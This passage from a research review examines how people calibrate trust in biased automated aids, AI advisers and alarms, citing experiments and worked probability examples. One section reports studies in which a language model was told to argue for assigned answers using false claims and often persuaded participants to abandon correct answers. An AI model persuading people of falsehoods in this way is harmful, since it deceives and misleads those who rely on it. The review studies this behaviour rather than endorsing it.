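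| AI and information given | Recognised the bias | Trust in the AI's predictions | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, not told | 26% | 5.2 | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| Overconfident, told | 74% | 4.4 | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Underconfident, not told | 29% | 5.0 | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| Underconfident, told | 76% | 4.4 | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| Well calibrated, not told | – | 5.2 | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
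| Well calibrated, told | – | 5.0 | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |

Without help, only about a quarter of participants recognised either bias, which isn't surprising, since they could compare the AI only with their own uncertain judgements. Trust didn't differ significantly between the three groups, but behaviour did. People followed the overconfident AI too often when it was wrong and rejected the underconfident one too often when it was right. With either bias, their accuracy was around 5 points lower than it could have been.

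The warning and feedback helped about three-quarters of participants recognise the bias, but their accuracy hardly changed. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell but disuse rose, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Trust in the AI's predictions also fell, even though they were as accurate as before. Feedback about accuracy can't explain this drop, because people with the well-calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback about an equally accurate system and kept their trust.

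The results for the underconfident AI most clearly suggest that people discounted the AI instead of correcting for its bias. Someone who learns that an AI is better than it claims should follow it more. But participants trusted its predictions less, and the small drop in disuse was not significant. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social standards to machines, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

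The wording of the warning may also have caused trouble. Its example of an overconfident AI reported 90 per cent confidence and was right 70 per cent of the time, while its example of an underconfident AI reported 70 and was right 90. Both gaps are 20 points, twice the real one. A participant who took the example literally would have adjusted the overconfident AI's average confidence from 80 per cent to 60, which is worse than an unaided person's accuracy, when the correct figure was 70. Li and colleagues also combined the warning with feedback and ran the two experiments separately, so comparing them can't show whether the warning or the feedback caused the changes.

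### From agencies and news stations to automated aids

The gallery task has the same numerical structure as a biased range finder with some noise, and its two phases resemble calibrating an instrument and then using it where nobody can check the readings. The finding that people subtract part of a learned bias should therefore be relevant to numerical aids. It is much less certain how much of the bias people would subtract when using such an aid, because participants in the gallery task believed the estimates came from art agencies, and those in Schulz and colleagues' study believed they came from panels of experts.

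Describing a biased source as a machine rather than as human could make people correct for its bias either more or less. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, participants deferred more to the same answers when they thought an AI had given them. If people expect more accuracy from a machine than from an art agency, they will need more evidence before they fully correct for its bias. But people are used to bathroom scales and clocks that are off by a constant amount, and they may find it easier to subtract from an instrument's reading than from an expert's opinion. None of these experiments gave people the same biased numbers under both descriptions.

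Operators often have stronger reasons to correct for bias than the gallery's managers did. A bias that cancels out when comparing two paintings still causes an error when a gunner needs the distance to one target or a nurse needs to measure a single dose. Operators may also have months of experience with one instrument, whereas participants had 12 comparisons with each agency and 2 seconds for each choice. Vidal-Perez and colleagues still regard their results as a lower bound on the harm from bias, because real biases are usually more complicated than a constant $3. If an aid's bias is constant and every uncorrected error has consequences for the operator, the shortfall may well be smaller than in the gallery.

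## Learning that an adviser is consistently wrong, with and without feedback

When a question has only two possible answers, an operator can reverse the advice instead of correcting a number. An adviser who is always wrong is then as useful as one who is always right. An adviser who is right half the time at random is useless, because neither following nor reversing the advice beats a coin toss. An adviser's value depends on how far their accuracy is from 50 per cent, in either direction.

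The operator has to recognise the pattern before reversing the advice. A random adviser would make four errors in a row only one time in 16. If the operator initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, then after four errors in a row the chance that the next answer is right is one in six, and the operator should start reversing. But suppose the operator starts with as much trust as if they had already seen the adviser get eight out of ten answers right. After four errors, the record is effectively eight right out of 14, or 57 per cent, and following the adviser still looks slightly better than reversing.

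### Conversations with an AI adviser

Jones and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI adviser after four such errors. They wrote 30 two-choice questions, half on physics and the rest on probability, logic and general facts. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants answered all 30 and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five questions with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again.

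The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth). The experimenters told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false claims if necessary. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

The adviser established a record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth it always disagreed, and the main measure was how many participants switched to its answer. Participants with feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

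The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all undergraduates at one American university. The fourth had 263 decision-makers recruited online. The third experiment also tested a bare hint, which stated an answer without an argument, and the fourth included human advisers. The table shows the percentage of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the final trial.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
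|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, participants followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without it, an AI that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The third experiment provides the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned participants to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two took place at different times. Among its 97 participants without feedback, the advantage of the AI with the good record had a rough 95 per cent confidence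 interval of −30 to +10 points. With feedback, the advantage was 46 points.

The overall level of persuasion depended heavily on how sure participants were. In the first two experiments, the final question was one they had been unsure about, with average confidence just over 20 per cent. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching to the AI's answer meant giving up a correct one. Even then, 21 per cent switched after seeing the AI proved wrong four times.

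An AI's record also mattered more than a person's. In the fourth experiment, a perfect record raised the AI's success by 35 points compared with a mixed record. It raised a human adviser's success by only 6 points, which was not significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see machines as more deterministic and so expect their past behaviour to continue. If so, people should learn a constant error more readily from a machine. However, the human advisers also had to defend answers they often didn't understand, and their poor explanations may have kept them from getting credit for being right.

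### Ignoring bad advice or reversing it

The number of participants who switched can't show whether anyone reversed the bad AI's advice. There were only two possible answers and the AI always disagreed in the final trial, so participants who reversed its advice and participants who ignored it both kept their original answer. A trial in which the AI agreed with the participant would separate the two groups, because only those who reversed its advice would switch.

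Participants' confidence provides some indirect evidence of whether they reversed the advice. Anyone who expects an adviser to be wrong should become more confident when it disagrees with them. Participants in the first experiment had plenty of room to do so, since their average confidence on the final question was only 21 per cent. Instead, their confidence moved 19 points towards the answer of the AI that had always been wrong. Given how unsure participants were, Jones and colleagues expected 40 per cent to switch to the AI's answer by chance. Widespread reversal would have pushed the figure below that, but it was higher. A few people may have reversed the advice, but most clearly didn't.

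The AI that was right half the time is the closest these experiments come to a randomly wrong adviser. It is an imperfect comparison, because following it gives the right answer half the time and following the consistently wrong AI never does. Still, if participants had valued an adviser for the information they could extract from it, they would have rated the consistently wrong AI above the random one. With feedback, they rated how likely they would be to follow the consistently wrong AI's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for the random AI and 4.1 for the one that was always right. These ratings give no evidence that the consistency of the errors increased trust.

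Participants may have had little reason to expect the errors to continue. On a question with two answers, an adviser with no relevant knowledge should be right about half the time. An adviser that is wrong every time must either be deliberately giving the wrong answer or have a misconception that the questions happen to expose. When asked why the AI had been wrong, participants rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. Someone who attributed four errors to ignorance would sensibly ignore the adviser, but would not count on a fifth error. Ota and colleagues' participants also underused sources that were usually wrong, even though they could see the exact probabilities.

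### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People without feedback can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) propose in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that people trust an adviser more for agreeing with them, especially when they are confident in their own answer. If you are sure of your answer, you can be equally sure that anyone who disagrees is wrong, but a disagreement tells you little about the adviser if you were guessing.

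This works when the two make their errors independently. Suppose that the operator is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*. On a question with two answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

An operator who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with an 80 per cent accurate adviser in 62 per cent of cases, and with a 60 per cent accurate one in 54 per cent. Agreement rates rank the advisers correctly but shrink the 20-point difference in their accuracy to 8 points. In cases where the operator is sure and is right 90 per cent of the time, the agreement rates are 74 and 58 per cent, a difference of 16 points, so those cases deserve more weight.

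The method fails when *a* is one half, because the formula then gives a probability of agreement of one half whatever the adviser's accuracy. Participants in Jones and colleagues' first two experiments were close to this, averaging 49 per cent accuracy on the 30 questions. Their confidence was little help in identifying which answers were right. Across the experiments, 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

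The questions chosen for the first four conversations removed any remaining information. The participant had confidently got two of them right and two wrong. An AI that was always right agreed with the participant on the first two and disagreed on the others, while an AI that was always wrong did the opposite. Both therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice, at similar levels of confidence. Jones and colleagues note that this balance may have prevented participants from learning from agreement. Their result without feedback is strong evidence that people can't detect a bad adviser when their own knowledge doesn't help them judge it, but operators who are usually right when they feel sure should do better.

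Pescetelli and Yeung tested such people. Their participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which contained more. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone's accuracy near 71 per cent. After giving an answer and a confidence rating, participants heard from one of several virtual advisers and could revise both. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the other half got no feedback on individual answers. The experimenters measured trust by ratings of each adviser's competence, and measured influence by how much participants' confidence changed after the advice.

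In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time, independently of the participant. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both the group with feedback and the group without it. Participants also rated them as more competent overall, although the difference fell just short of significance in the group without feedback. People can therefore learn something about an adviser's accuracy without seeing the right answer.

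### Why agreement hides a shared bias

Operators cannot reliably judge an adviser by comparing its answers with their own when both tend to make the same mistakes. In their 2019 preprint of the paper, Pescetelli and Yeung call this an inherent flaw, because anyone who judges by agreement will overrate an adviser who agrees with them when they are wrong.

In a hypothetical task, an operator judges which box in each of 100 pairs has more dots. The left box has more in 50 pairs and the right box has more in the other 50. The operator leans towards "left" and correctly judges all 50 left cases but only 20 of the right cases, an accuracy of 70 per cent. Three advisers are also 70 per cent accurate. The first leans left and errs on the same 30 pairs as the operator. The second errs independently of the operator. The third leans right, so all 30 of its errors are on left cases.

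| Adviser | Agrees when the operator is right (70 cases) | Agrees when the operator is wrong (30 cases) | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bias | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Independent errors | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| Opposite bias | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An operator without feedback sees only the last column. The adviser with the same bias never disagrees, so it seems perfect, and the operator takes its 30 errors for correct answers. The adviser with the opposite bias disagrees most of the time. An operator who knew their own accuracy was 70 per cent, and assumed that the adviser's errors were independent of their own, would conclude that this adviser was right only 25 per cent of the time and might even start reversing sound advice. The opposite bias is easy to notice, but the operator blames the adviser for every disagreement, including the 30 cases in which the operator was wrong. In this example,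 the answers on which the two agree are all correct.

Giving more weight to confident answers helps only if operators feel unsure when they are wrong. If the lean to the left makes wrong answers feel like guesses, the operator gives the adviser little credit for agreeing with them. But if the lean makes those answers feel obviously right, an adviser with the same bias earns the most credit when both are wrong. An aid that passes its bias on to the operator, as the algorithms did in the perceptual tasks, would also come to agree with the operator more often and might gain trust for that reason.

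Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, again with 46 participants, created something close to a shared bias by varying advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. When the participant was right, two of the four advisers each agreed about 5.5 times in 7. When the participant was wrong, one of these two agreed only about 0.5 times in 3 and the other about 2.5 times in 3. The first was 80 per cent accurate and agreed 60 per cent of the time, while the second was 60 per cent accurate and agreed 80 per cent of the time.

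Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent, and accuracy had no reliable effect on the ratings. Accurate advisers did have somewhat more influence on participants' behaviour, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect on both ratings and influence. The effect of agreement was weaker, though participants still favoured advisers who agreed with them.

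### Advisers who agree at different levels of confidence

The third experiment tested the role of confidence with three advisers matched on accuracy (70 per cent) and overall agreement (58 per cent). The advisers differed only in when they agreed with a participant whose first answer was right.

| Participant's first answer | Bias-sharing adviser agrees | Unbiased adviser agrees | Anti-bias adviser agrees |
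|---|---|---|---|
| Right, low confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Right, medium confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right, high confidence | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The advisers' names describe what they were meant to resemble. None of them favoured left or right, so this experiment tests how people assign credit for agreement. The second experiment is closer to a real shared bias.

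The anti-bias adviser was the most useful because it gave better information when participants were unsure. Suppose a participant with low confidence has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the adviser disagrees. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to 30 per cent if the adviser is the anti-bias one, which is a good reason to switch. With the bias-sharing adviser it falls only to 46 per cent, so switching would make little difference. When participants were confident, disagreement from either adviser would rarely have justified a switch.

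The 25 participants with feedback rated the anti-bias adviser highest and the bias-sharing adviser lowest. The 23 without feedback rated the bias-sharing adviser highest and were influenced most by it. Feedback significantly changed the pattern of both ratings and influence, which is good evidence that people judge advisers differently without feedback.

The evidence for the exact rule, weighting by confidence, is weaker. Without feedback, participants rated the bias-sharing adviser clearly above the unbiased one, but not significantly above the anti-bias adviser, even on a one-tailed test. They also rated the anti-bias adviser slightly above the unbiased one, whereas the rule predicts the reverse. The groups were small, so that difference may be due to chance.

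### How many errors people need to see

Estimates of an aid's reliability are sensitive if they rise and fall with its true reliability, and calibrated if they match it. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both properties for an automated decision support system, varying how much experience users have with it and how noticeable its errors are.

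Jones and colleagues' participants can be assessed on the same two counts. After the last conversation, they rated from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had said wrong things. The table converts these ratings to percentages by treating 1 as never and 7 as always, so the percentages only roughly reflect what participants meant. The true rates include the fifth conversation, in which the AI was right for half of the participants regardless of its record.

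| Record in the first four conversations | True error rate | Estimate with feedback | Estimate without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10% | 33% | 33% |
| Right half the time | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 90% | 77% | 50% |

With feedback, participants' estimates of how often each AI erred followed the actual differences but were too close to the middle. Without feedback, participants could tell that the best AI erred less than the others, but they did not distinguish the AI that was always wrong from the one that was right half the time. An operator has to make that distinction to know whether reversing the advice is worthwhile.

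When feedback marked every error, participants changed their behaviour within a few cases. In the first experiment, the consistently wrong AI persuaded 56 per cent of the participants it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35 per cent in the fourth, after they had seen three errors. Only about half of the 37 participants in that group contributed to each figure, so the size of the fall is uncertain. People seem to need more cases to learn from agreement alone. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants rated each adviser before the task and again after about 20 encounters, by which time the better advisers had made about four errors and the worse ones about eight. Neither the ratings nor the advisers' influence changed notably over time during the task, so most of the learning had probably happened by that second rating.

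How easily participants noticed an error depended on what they knew and how well the AI defended it. In one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, the false answer was that it reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 instead of day 9. The AI abandoned that answer in 54 per cent of the conversations in which it had to defend it, but on 11 of the 30 questions it never backed down. Even errors that participants resisted did little to change their view of the adviser. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the AI persuaded 81 per cent of the participants it disagreed with when it argued for a true answer and 48 per cent when it argued for a false one. Yet its bad record did not make it less persuasive in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the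 adviser was unreliable.

Explanations may also slow learning when feedback is available. In the third experiment, reliance on hints that were always wrong fell from 29 to 4 per cent over the first four trials, while reliance on the consistently wrong AI in conversation fell only from 61 to 42 per cent. The difference between these declines is not firmly established, because a good record raised persuasion by a statistically similar amount for hints and conversations. Unlike the conversational AI, most of the aids in earlier sections gave only a number, a label or a movement of the crosshair, so an operator who had learned to distrust one would not face a new argument the next time it gave an output.

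## Alarms that err mostly in one direction

An alarm gives the operator even less information than an AI adviser does, because it only sounds or stays silent, but it can still be biased. A false-alarm-prone alarm errs mostly by sounding when there is no danger, and a miss-prone alarm errs mostly by staying silent when there is danger. An operator can't subtract this kind of bias from the output, as they could with a range finder, but they can use it to decide which of the alarm's outputs to check.

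### Sensitivity and the threshold for warning

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, treats an alarm as a device that measures the evidence of danger in each case and sounds when the evidence passes a threshold. Dangerous cases produce more evidence on average than safe ones, but the two overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. The alarm's sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations of the evidence. The threshold determines which errors the alarm makes. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms.

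Let *H* be the share of dangerous cases in which the alarm sounds and *F* the share of safe cases in which it sounds. If *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *c* describes the threshold. It is zero for a balanced alarm, negative for a false-alarm-prone one and positive for a miss-prone one.

Operators cannot correct for a system prone to false alarms by applying one rule to every warning, because only some of the warnings are false and the alarm sounds the same whether the evidence was overwhelming or barely over the threshold. Reversing every warning would work with an adviser who was always wrong, but with this kind of alarm it would usually create more errors than it removed.

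An operator who could see the evidence behind each warning could apply a stricter threshold of their own, which is the nearest equivalent to subtracting a bias. A displayed confidence level comes close to providing that evidence, though most alarms do not show one. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students searched radar images for a target with an aid that never missed one but often raised false alarms. The aid displayed its confidence as 75, 50 or 25 per cent, and targets were present in those percentages of the images. When the images were clear, students reported a target in 77, 52 and 34 per cent of them respectively, so they did not treat all the aid's advice alike.

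### Which outputs to check

Suppose an operator faces 100 cases, half of them dangerous, with an alarm that is right in 80. The 20 errors could be split evenly between false alarms and misses, or they could be mostly one kind.

| | Balanced | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 40 | 48 | 32 |
| False alarms | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Correct silences | 40 | 32 | 48 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 | 18 |
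| Share of warnings that are right | 80% | 73% | 94% |
| Share of silences that are right | 80% | 94% | 73% |
| Accuracy after checking every warning | 90% (50 checks) | 98% (66 checks) | 82% (34 checks) |
| Accuracy after checking every silence | 90% (50 checks) | 82% (34 checks) | 98% (66 checks) |

The last two rows assume that a check always reveals the truth. An operator who checks every warning is right 98 per cent of the time with the false-alarm-prone alarm and 90 per cent with the balanced one, but the false-alarm-prone alarm requires 16 more checks. With the same 66 checks, an operator of the balanced alarm could check all 50 warnings and 16 of the silences, and would be right about 93 per cent of the time. An operator of the false-alarm-prone alarm who spread 66 checks at random over warnings and silences would be equally accurate. The biased alarm is therefore more useful only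 to an operator who knows which way it errs and checks accordingly.

The comparison favours the biased alarms in one respect, because an alarm with such lopsided errors needs a *d*′ of 2.1 to be right in 80 cases, while the balanced alarm needs only 1.7. If a designer lowered the balanced alarm's threshold until it missed 2 dangers instead of 10, it would raise about 26 false alarms and be right in only 72 cases. An operator who checked all 74 of its warnings would still reach 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 95 per cent for the same number of checks on the balanced alarm. But an operator with time for only 50 checks would do no better with the lower threshold (89 per cent compared with 90).

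Equally accurate alarms do equal damage only if a miss is as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss does ten times as much damage, the balanced alarm's errors do 110 units of damage, compared with 38 for the false-alarm-prone alarm and 182 for the miss-prone one. This is why designers of alarms for serious dangers usually choose a low threshold. Danger is also rarer in practice than in the example. If only 5 cases in 100 were dangerous, the false-alarm-prone alarm would give about 5 correct warnings and 34 false ones, so only 12 per cent of its warnings would be right. Its overall accuracy would fall to 66 per cent, while the balanced alarm's would stay at 80 per cent.

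### Dependence on warnings and on silence

An operator can depend on an alarm's warnings, by acting on them, or on its silence, by holding back while there is no warning. Alarm researchers call the first compliance and the second reliance, a narrower meaning than the usual one of acting on an aid's output. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that both terms describe observable behaviour and imply nothing about its cause.

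Ideally, the operator sets dependence on warnings by the share of warnings that are right and, separately, dependence on silence by the share of silences that are right. An operator of the alarm in the example, which is prone to false alarms, should therefore check its warnings and mostly accept its silences. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do this.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while they watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures. Students had no aid, a perfect one, or one that was right in 48 of 80 trials. The imperfect aid's 32 errors were either all false alarms or all misses. Dixon and colleagues told students in advance which way their aid would err, and the screen showed after each trial whether the student's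 answer was right. The experiment did not include an imperfect aid of the same accuracy that made false alarms and misses in equal numbers.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid could safely ignore the gauge until a warning came, because the aid never missed a failure. But even before any warning, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and between 98 and 131 for students with a perfect aid or none. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms made students depend less on the aid's silence as well as on its warnings, whereas misses seemed to reduce only their dependence on its silence. The false-alarm-prone group also detected failures less well (a *d*′ of 2.0) than the miss-prone group (2.6) or students with no aid (3.0).

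The students' answers suggest more trust in the aid's silences than their tracking does. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted 92 per cent of its silences, almost the same as students with the perfect aid (93 per cent). They may have watched the gauge early to get a head start on checking a warning, which they could expect because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Tracking error doesn't show whether they were preparing for a warning or distrusted the silence. Evidence from eye movements is ambiguous in the same way. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where pilots looked and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention to the raw data and away from their other tasks.

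Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, avoided this problem by measuring only answers. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained one. A red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue appeared two seconds before each image, so both kinds of error were equally visible, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. The study measured dependence by how far each cue shifted a student's own threshold from where it was without cues.

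Two groups had red cues that were right 90 per cent of the time. Their green cues were right 75 per cent of the time in one group and 95 per cent in the other. Dependence on red did not differ between these groups, and it should not have. The other two groups had green cues that were right 90 per cent of the time and red cues that were right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Their dependence on green should not have differed either, but students whose red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time did not depend on green at all, because of the errors in red. The groups with less accurate cues had a less sensitive aid overall, but that can't explain the result, because the same difference in sensitivity did not change dependence on red in the first two groups.

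The two groups with less accurate cues had mirror-image aids, each right about 81 per cent of the time, and students performed about equally well with either. Again, no group had a balanced aid of that accuracy. Students in all four groups would have detected the digit better by simply following the cues. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that people and alarms together often perform worse than the alarm alone.

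Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found that people adjusted their dependence on warnings and on silence separately, which the other two experiments did not find. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system. Half used a system prone to false alarms and half used one prone to misses, each at both 90 and 60 per cent reliability. More false alarms reduced dependence on warnings but not on silence, and more misses reduced dependence on silence but not on warnings. This design can show whether one type of error affects both kinds of dependence, because it varies the number of errors while keeping their direction the same. It did not include an equally accurate system with balanced errors, so it can't show whether operators benefit when an alarm errs mostly in one direction.

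In the most recent experiment, published in February 2026 as *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues had 68 participants monitor simulated drones with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. The researchers made false alarms and misses equally noticeable to test whether earlier differences between the two had arisen only because false alarms are harder to overlook. Participants depended more on warnings when the aid was prone to misses, and more on silence when it was prone to false alarms.

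Participants therefore distinguished between the two outputs in the right direction, and the conspicuousness of false alarms can't fully explain the difference. But the experiment compared two biased aids and didn't include a balanced aid of equal accuracy. The result would look the same if false alarms reduced dependence on warnings a lot and on silence a little, while misses did the opposite. The experiment is consistent with both Chancey and Handley's separate adjustment and the spillover that Wiczorek and colleagues found.

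Some drivers seem to give up on an alarm. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, which added false alarms to the misses of the first, participants ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability. People can also depend on an aid too much. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* estimates that people would do better without an aid when its reliability is below roughly 75 per cent, but may still use it. The aids in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were 60 per cent reliable, well below that threshold, which may be why students did worse with them than with no aid.

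### Trust in false-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids

Operators depended on the two drone aids differently but trusted them similarly. Jackson and colleagues found that, on several measures, false alarms and misses reduced trust by a similar amount. An operator can therefore trust two aids equally and use them in opposite ways.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to an equal-cost comparison. Seventy participants searched sonar images for mines, alone and with an aid that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The aid made 17 errors in 100 images at each of two thresholds, with a *d*′ of about 2. At the higher threshold it made 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and at the lower one 12 false alarms and 5 misses. The study did not include a balanced aid, which would have made about 16 errors at the same sensitivity.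 The two thresholds biased the aid moderately in opposite directions, so the experiment tests the effect of the bias's direction, not whether people prefer biased errors to mixed ones.

Trust did not differ significantly between the thresholds, but participants who learned the false-alarm rate before each block of images trusted the aid more than those who did not. The uninformed participants were slightly more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms. They may have adopted some of the aid's bias or just followed some of its extra warnings, and without feedback on their answers they had little way to notice either. The informed participants showed no significant shift.

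The aid did not improve accuracy. Participants were right 84 per cent of the time without it once they had some practice, and 81 or 82 per cent of the time with it. A participant and an aid this accurate could together reach about 92 per cent if their errors were independent and the participant combined the two judgements perfectly. The achievable figure was probably lower, because an image that the aid gets wrong may also be hard for a person.

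A driving experiment appears to show that trust depends on the direction of error. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Jue Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 30 people in a simulated self-driving car. On each of 16 drives, the car approached a foggy intersection, reported whether it had detected an obstacle, and suggested braking or going straight on. The participant had seven seconds to choose. The car's reports were right 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time, depending on the participant's group. A message before each drive gave this reliability as either a chance of success or a chance of failure.

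Reliability had a large effect on trust, which averaged 4.05, 3.40 and 3.09 out of 5 in the three groups. The wording of the message had no significant effect. Li and colleagues report that trust was significantly higher for false-alarm events (3.57) than for miss events (3.46), and conclude that the two kinds of error affect trust differently.

This conclusion is open to doubt because the situation itself probably explains most of the effect. An "event" was a kind of situation in which the car could make a particular error, whether or not it did. In the group whose car never erred, trust was still 0.09 points higher in false-alarm events, close to the overall difference of 0.11. It is also unclear which situation was which, because one passage of the method describes a false-alarm event as an empty intersection and another describes a collision with a pedestrian in a false-alarm event.

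The statistics are also inconclusive. The printed *F* value for the difference in trust, 2.844, is too small to be significant, but it is probably a copying error because it is identical to the value for wording. The reported means and standard deviations imply a value of about 5, which would be significant if all 480 ratings were independent, but the ratings came from only 30 people. Most importantly, participants met both kinds of event, and the experimenters told them before each drive that the car came from a different supplier. Participants therefore couldn't get to know a biased car or compare it with an equally accurate car whose errors were balanced. The experiment is better evidence about reliability than about the direction of error.

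Researchers also disagree about whether trust explains how people respond to alarms. Chancey and Handley found that trust accounted for the effect of false alarms on how much people depended on warnings, but their analysis favoured trust having no such role in the effect of misses on how much people depended on silence. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey's 2016 dissertation on an experiment of the same design, argues that trust matters when the operator faces a noticeable choice and recognises a risk. Unlike silence, which requires no response, a warning presents such a choice. But Wiczorek and Manzey found that people's responses to warnings followed how reliable they thought the alarm was, and that trust did not account for the link. If operators can act directly on an estimate of reliability, a designer might change how they respond without changing their trust.

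Distrust of one alarm can also spread to another. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, gave participants two drones to monitor and varied the drones' reliability and the direction of their errors. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable one less. In Muir and Moray's dairy plant, by contrast, distrust did not spread between independent components. Two drones doing the same job probably look more like parts of a single system than a pump and a heater do. An operator whose distrust spreads this way will check outputs that need no checking, which wastes the time that knowing an alarm's bias could save.

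### Recent errors and easy errors

Operators can trust two alarms differently even when both make the same number of errors of each kind, because trust also depends on when the errors occur. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez (2006) had participants steer a simulated farm vehicle by hand while using an imperfect collision-avoidance system. Participants trusted the system less and judged it less reliable when its errors were more recent. The direction of the errors also affected how participants depended on the system during warnings and silences. *Understanding reliance on automation* (Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) appears to describe the same work, with 60 younger and 60 older adults driving a virtual combine harvester. According to the 2006 dissertation, older adults also adjusted to the system's characteristics but took longer.

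The order in which errors occur could affect how accurate an operator thinks an alarm is. Suppose the operator's estimate starts at 90 per cent and moves 5 per cent of the way towards 100 after each correct output and 5 per cent of the way towards zero after each error. Over 100 cases with 10 errors, the estimate ends above 99 per cent if all the errors come first and at about 60 per cent if they come last, although the alarm is 90 per cent accurate either way. Random errors sometimes cluster, so an operator who reacts this strongly to recent cases will think the alarm's accuracy has changed when it has not.

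*How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, citing Hoff and Bashir, states that an early failure damages confidence more than a later one. *Learning From the Slips of Others* similarly describes a "first failure effect" that strongly influences everything that follows. In *How Can I Trust You?*, however, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) made driving automation fail either early or late in a simulated drive, and drivers' trust fell at once but fully recovered over time. A first failure may cause the largest immediate drop in trust and still matter little by the end of a long faultless period, so these results conflict less than they seem to. An experimenter who measures trust only at the end will mostly record the effect of recent errors.

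The difficulty of the cases matters too. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites 2006 work by Madhavan and colleagues as evidence that people's dependence on an aid changes with how obvious its errors are. *Learning From the Slips of Others* explains that errors stand out when operators could easily have done the task themselves. Operators may also reason that an aid that fails on easy cases will surely fail on hard ones. That reasoning is often sound when judging a person, but different cases may be difficult for a machine. An odd shadow might cause a sonar aid to miss a mine that anyone could see, even if the aid still finds faint ones that people overlook.

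Errors that an operator can easily spot may reduce trust in an aid the most while doing the least harm. Suppose two alarms are each right in 80 cases out of 100. The first errs only in cases the operator can judge at a glance, and the second only in cases the operator cannot judge. An operator who overrides the first alarm whenever it is obviously wrong will make no errors, while one who relies on the second will make 20. But the operator sees all 20 of the first alarm's errors and, without feedback, may see none of the second's.

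## Removing, disclosing or keeping a known bias

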